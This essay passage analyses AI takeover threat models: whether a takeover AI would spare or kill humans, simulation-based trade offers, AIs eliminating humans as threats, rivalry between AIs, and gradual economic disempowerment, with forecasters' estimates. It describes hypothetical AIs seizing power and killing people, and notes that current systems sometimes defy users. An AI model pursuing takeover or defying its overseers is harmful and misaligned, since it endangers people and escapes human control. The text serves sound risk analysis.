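Greenblatt accepts that an AI could care about the wrong thing, but he thinks that respecting what existing people want is a fairly natural form of concern. If humans met aliens who wanted to stay on their planet as they were, he doubts that we would do anything to them as bad as killing them. An AI with the same attitude could ask people whether they wanted to be scanned or edited, without needing a complete theory of human welfare. Most would say no. Keeping them alive in their bodies would take few extra resources, so the AI would have little reason to overrule them.

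This seems the best reply available, but it applies only to an AI that cares about particular people and their wishes. An AI that values human beings as a kind of thing, the way a collector values butterflies, has no reason to ask what they want. The same difference appeared in the Bit Universe, where a bonus for the pattern 0101 protected the human region but a high value on its 1s did not. Researchers do not yet know which sort of concern training tends to produce, or whether that concern would stay the same once an AI could build any imitation it liked.

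### Payment by distant civilisations

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them if somebody else offered it something in return. The offer would have to come from far away, because humans on Earth would have nothing left to trade. An AI spreading through space might expect to meet aliens who would give it something for living humans, or for stored scans of their brains. A stranger proposal involves trade with parties the AI never meets.

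In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi imagines that some civilisation like ours builds a safe superintelligence and comes to own much of its universe. The civilisation then runs many simulations of worlds where an AI is about to take over. It gives ten real planets to any simulated AI that leaves the people in its world alone, and at most a computer to live on to any that harms them. An AI that took over our world could not be sure whether it was in one of these simulations. To earn the reward, it would have to commit to sparing people before it became clever enough to find out.

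Let *p* be the probability the AI gives to being in one of these simulations. By sparing people it gains ten planets if it is, and loses one planet, the Earth, if it is not. It should spare them if

10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%.

However, offering the AI one planet would not be enough. If leaving people free on Earth delayed the AI by a year, it would lose some 200 billion stars, and ten planets would not make up for that. The civilisation would have to offer several galaxies, which is no longer the trivial amount that Matolcsi describes. It could still spare them, since four galaxies are only one part in five billion of what it might own, and Christiano has suggested that people would give up more than a billionth of a universe to survive.

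Matolcsi quotes and answers several objections from Soares. One is that successful civilisations may be too rare. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, history keeps splitting into branches, and humans in a branch where things went well might trade some of their resources for the survival of those in a branch where they did not. But if our success would have taken 75 lucky coin flips, the successful branches would have only one part in 2⁷⁵ of the total weight. That is less than one part in 10²², so everything they owned would not be enough to secure a single star for the rest. Matolcsi answers that our chances are surely better than that, and that the branches could have separated 200 years ago, when much more was undecided, rather than today.

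Soares also doubts the survivors would spend their wealth on this. Matolcsi says he would, and that a few such people would be enough. He published the idea partly so that a future AI might read it and take the offer seriously.

Someone willing to pay an AI to spare humanity might still not want what we want. Some might pay for people to live freely on a living planet, others for a perfect record of humanity in the 2020s. In the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, one critic argued that an AI unsure of its customers would do best to store everyone digitally, since it could offer the scans to the widest range of buyers and rebuild the rest later. Greenblatt thought it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people consider as bad as death.

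Nobody has any evidence about what distant civilisations want, or about whether an AI would change its plans because of it. Yet when asked, Greenblatt guessed that 60% of his confidence rested on such civilisations rewarding the AI for sparing humans, and 40% on the AI's own concern. His estimates of the chance that an AI would care enough by itself range from 35% to a little over 50%. Replacing the 85% in his calculation with 35% raises the chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity from 28% to about 70%.

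## Other causes of harm: threat, rivalry and slow displacement

An AI might kill people even if it had no use for their land or energy. Farmers shot wolves and thylacines to protect their sheep, and an AI could have a similar reason to attack people who might switch it off. Rival AIs might fight over resources that a single AI would have let humans keep. People could also lose their land and income in ordinary markets, without any AI attacking them.

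### Humans as a threat

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which could stand a chance against the first even if humans alone could not. He thinks the first would find it easier to kill everyone than to secure all its factories and computers against a future rival, or to watch people closely enough to stop them from building one in secret.

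Even a small risk could make this worthwhile. Suppose an AI thinks that if it ignores humans, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they will build a rival that takes half of everything. Ignoring them then means an expected loss of one part in 2,000 of everything. That is 500,000 times as much as a billionth, the most that Christiano thought an AI would lose by keeping Earth liveable. A concern for humans just strong enough to make an AI accept the smaller loss would be far too weak to make it accept this risk.

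But an AI could also guard people. The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Soares that several superintelligent AI police for every human would need little energy compared with the human body. Even if each person had two guards that used a kilowatt each, far more than he thought they would need, guarding eight billion people would take 16 terawatts, about one part in 24 trillion of the Sun's output.

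Sixteen terawatts is also most of the energy humanity uses today, so an AI that had only just taken over could not spare it. It might still find it easier to protect itself by seizing the chip factories and data centres than by killing everyone. Nobody can train a superintelligence without advanced chips, so controlling these sites would remove most of the threat.

Christiano agrees with Shulman about very powerful AIs. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely by using less than a trillionth of its resources. He worries more about weaker AIs, which might carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no reliable way to stop people except by killing them. Greenblatt also expects a weaker AI to kill a larger share of humanity, and adds that failed takeover attempts could kill many people too. But an AI that still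 needed human allies might spare people to keep those allies.

This danger is therefore greatest when the power gap is fairly narrow, whereas the argument about resources needs a wide one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that people could stop a hostile AI only before it became superintelligent. People and the AI might therefore each have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. Rival governments could face the same problem. States have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and Rendall and colleagues think a race to superintelligence could tempt them to do so again. They add that this may not happen, because the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such a war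 could kill huge numbers of people before any AI had taken over.

### Rivalry between AIs

In his 2023 comment on Soares's post, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. He ranked conflict between powerful AIs first among the possible causes. He also listed weak AIs that kill people while taking over, and AIs with unusual preferences, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre or disliking humans. He considered an AI that "literally doesn't care at all" and kills people for resources less likely than any of these.

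He ranked rivalry so high because it changes what a small amount of time or energy is worth. Suppose two AIs each control ten terawatts and humans use five. An AI with no rival, which expects to own billions of stars, would lose almost nothing by leaving humans their five terawatts. But if the two AIs are at war, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its energy, the AI that seizes the human share raises its chance from 50% to 60%. On average, that increase is worth a tenth of everything the winner will own, which is a hundred million times as much as a billionth of it.

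If one AI holds back and its rival takes the five terawatts, the first AI's chance falls to 40%. Both AIs might care about people and still take what people live on, much as hunters who valued mammoths killed them because another band would have killed them anyway.

Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, rivalry would matter little. Several AIs might also avoid war by dividing everything among themselves, but one reader of his post remarked that they could "forget to include humanity in negotiations".

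### Estimates by cause

In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt attributes the deaths he expects after a takeover to three causes. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years.

| Cause | Deaths short of certain extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |
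| An active wish to kill people, or to do something as bad | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. Adding the last column gives 24%, in line with his overall estimate of about 25% for extinction. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is then

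0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half.

Greenblatt thinks that because people feature so heavily in an AI's training, it could come to want something that is harmful for humans in particular. For example, it might rewire everyone's brains so that they approved of it. He considers this unlikely because an AI that reflected on its values would probably end up wanting something less specific.

Greenblatt counts deaths from an industrial race between AIs under industrial expansion, while Christiano counts them under conflict. Christiano's ranking therefore may not contradict Greenblatt's estimate, in which industrial expansion accounts for most of the extinction risk. When Greenblatt estimated the chance that industry would kill a large share of people, he attributed slightly more than half of it to AIs with no motive to spare anyone, and the rest to AIs whose motive to spare people failed.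 If the extinction risk from industrial expansion divides in the same way, wholly indifferent AIs account for about 8 of the 24 percentage points of total extinction risk. Their share is probably somewhat larger, since an AI with no concern for people would be more likely to leave no survivors.

Another forecaster, replying to Greenblatt in 2026, expected many more deaths after a takeover. They gave a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of humanity, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover, but given a takeover, they expected about 89% of people to die. The 89% follows if takeover happens only in the first two cases and the second kills half of humanity on average, since (29 + 4)/37 ≈ 0.89.

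The forecaster's main reason was that people would fight back. Humans who saw the oceans about to boil would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them, so industry would be unlikely to kill half of humanity as a side effect. Armies, hospitals and power grids also tend to keep working for a while and then fail together. These are good reasons to expect extreme outcomes if people can still fight. They are weaker once an AI has effectively all power, as Greenblatt assumes, because people who cannot threaten it give it no reason to exterminate them.

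The forecaster also doubted that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully. Today's systems often defy people after lapsing into confusion or a malicious persona, and a superintelligence in such a state might kill everyone even if that left it worse off.

All these numbers are personal judgements, because there have been no takeovers to base them on. They differ because the forecasters imagine different AIs. Greenblatt thinks that whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people should make little difference to what anyone does now, because it would be terrible either way.

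### Losing land and income without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of what they live on even if no AI ever tried to seize power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they need people. Workers earn wages, and by spending them determine much of what firms produce. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and listen to them.

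If AIs worked better and more cheaply than people, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to competitors that didn't. Wages would become a smaller share of income, and people would have less influence over what firms made. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to care what workers wanted. People might vote to protect themselves, but the companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion.

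Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable and may even grow richer, but they direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities. AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making things that only humans need because other customers pay more. Entertainment and medicines might still be cheap, since both depend heavily on thinking that AI can do cheaply.

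In this scenario, people could lose their food supply even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. A solar company's AI buys a wheat field because the company can earn more from it than the farmer did, and the farmer sells willingly. The people who used to eat the wheat have no part in the sale. Their needs affect the price of land only as far as they have money to spend, so people with no money have no influence on it.

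People have starved before because food became too expensive. Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed at least two million people, happened although there was only about 5% less food than the average of the previous five years. Wartime spending had pushed the price of rice far above what rural labourers could pay. Some historians think the harvest was worse than Sen believed, but few deny that the price rise killed people who might otherwise have eaten. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) gives the more recent example of biofuels, which made motorists compete with hungry people for the same crops. It warns that if the economy grew enormously while food remained scarce, people with a tiny share of total income might not be able to afford enough to survive.

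Unlike a victim of takeover, the farmer and his neighbours could still change the law, for example to reserve farmland for food or to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. *Gradual Disempowerment* says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, because any group that held back would lose out to those that did not. That seems too pessimistic about the early stages, when people would still control governments and own nearly everything, but it is more convincing about the later ones, because people who waited until they were poor would have little to bargain with.

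*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment could cause unrest or lead governments to restrict AI, and either might interrupt that progress.

### Wages and land after full automation

Economists disagree about whether people could live on their wages once machines could do every job. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) imagines an economy where computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, because people's work becomes a tiny part of the total. Yet total wages are higher than before. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to, so an efficient economy has to pay them at least what they could earn there.

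This argument assumes that human skill and computing power are the only things in short supply. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with AI for them. He thinks the harm would be limited, partly because AI would help to increase the supply of both. Even if it didn't, he argues, the total income from wages and land would still rise. If he is right, people as a group would be better off as long as they own the land, but someone who has only a wage might not be.

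Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* shows how land could hold wages down. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every job.) Output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* and land *W*:

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, where a + b + c = 1.

AI workers count as labour, so labour and capital can both grow quickly, but the amount of land stays the same. Suppose labour and capital each grow *m*-fold and landowners receive a share *c* of all income. Wages then fall to *m*⁻ᶜ times their old level, because each worker has less land to work with, and the rent on a hectare rises to *m*¹⁻ᶜ times its old level. Better technology raises wages and rents in the same proportion, so it does not increase the amount of land a worker can rent. In the table, labour and capital grow a thousandfold and landowners receive a tenth of all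 income (*c* = 0.1).

| | Wage | Rent on a hectare | Land a day's wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stays the same | Half as much | 500 times as much | A thousandth as much |
| Technology becomes ten times as productive | 5 times as much | 5,000 times as much | A thousandth as much |

For example, feeding the average person takes about a fifth of a hectare of cropland. An American farmer pays roughly $400 a year to rent a hectare, so that much land rents for about $80 a year. After a 5,000-fold rise, it would rent for $400,000. A worker who used to earn $50,000 would earn $250,000. She could buy five times as much of most things but could not afford the land to feed herself.

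This depends on whether farming still needs as much land as it does now. If a hectare fed ten times as many people, her share of the land would rent for $40,000, and she could easily pay it. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) points out that people have used less land where it is expensive, for example by building skyscrapers, and that expensive land may eventually lead machines to settle beyond Earth. Farmers could stack crops indoors under lamps, but they would then compete with AI for electricity.

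The guess in Epoch AI's essay is a one-in-three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what people need to live, and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100. Fast innovation will probably keep wages up for a while, according to the essay, but it can't do so forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The essay does not predict that people will starve, and says they could live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

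*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that wages must collapse. In its model, income from work can survive even as the share of tasks that need humans shrinks towards zero, provided that machines and investment make the remaining human work productive fast enough. Whether that happens depends on how quickly the share shrinks and how quickly productivity rises, which nobody can yet measure.

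Jens Jørund Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* that AI cannot end scarcity, rejecting the hope that it will make everything so plentiful that nobody has to compete. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh give an economic reason for the same conclusion in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). An automated economy can build more robots, computers and power plants, but it cannot make more land, minerals or sunlight. They suggest that matter and energy may be the scarce resources in the long run.

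So people could have more of almost everything and still find land and energy harder to afford. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), when machines make other goods cheaper, the income from scarce assets rises only if automation frees resources that people do not then use up by buying more of those goods. The effect on each person depends on their income and how much of the scarce assets they own. A family that owns a farm might become very rich, while neighbours who rent a flat could no longer afford to stay.

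### Data centres today

Computing already competes with other uses of electricity and land on a small scale. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, which was about 1.5% of the world's electricity and 0.25% of its total energy supply. It expected their use to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Not all of the electricity used in 2024 was for AI, since data centres also store photographs and run banking systems. But the agency's director often says that there is "no AI without energy", according to Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026).

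Local effects can be much larger. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. The independent market monitor for the grid that serves all or part of 13 American states, from New Jersey to Illinois, calculated that data centres had added $9.3 billion to what customers would pay to reserve generating capacity for one year. Households share that expense even if they don't use AI.

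Data centres take up little land by comparison. Meta is building one of the largest on about nine square kilometres of former farmland in Louisiana. A thousand sites of that size would cover less than a tenth of one percent of the world's cropland, though their power stations would need more.

Companies are choosing to build these data centres because they expect customers to pay for computing, and no AI has chosen to take the land or electricity for itself. The figures therefore aren't evidence about an AI's motives, but they do show that a profitable new use can raise prices for people who get nothing from it. They also come from places where people can still refuse new data centres. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting them around Dublin in 2021 because it feared the city would run short of power.
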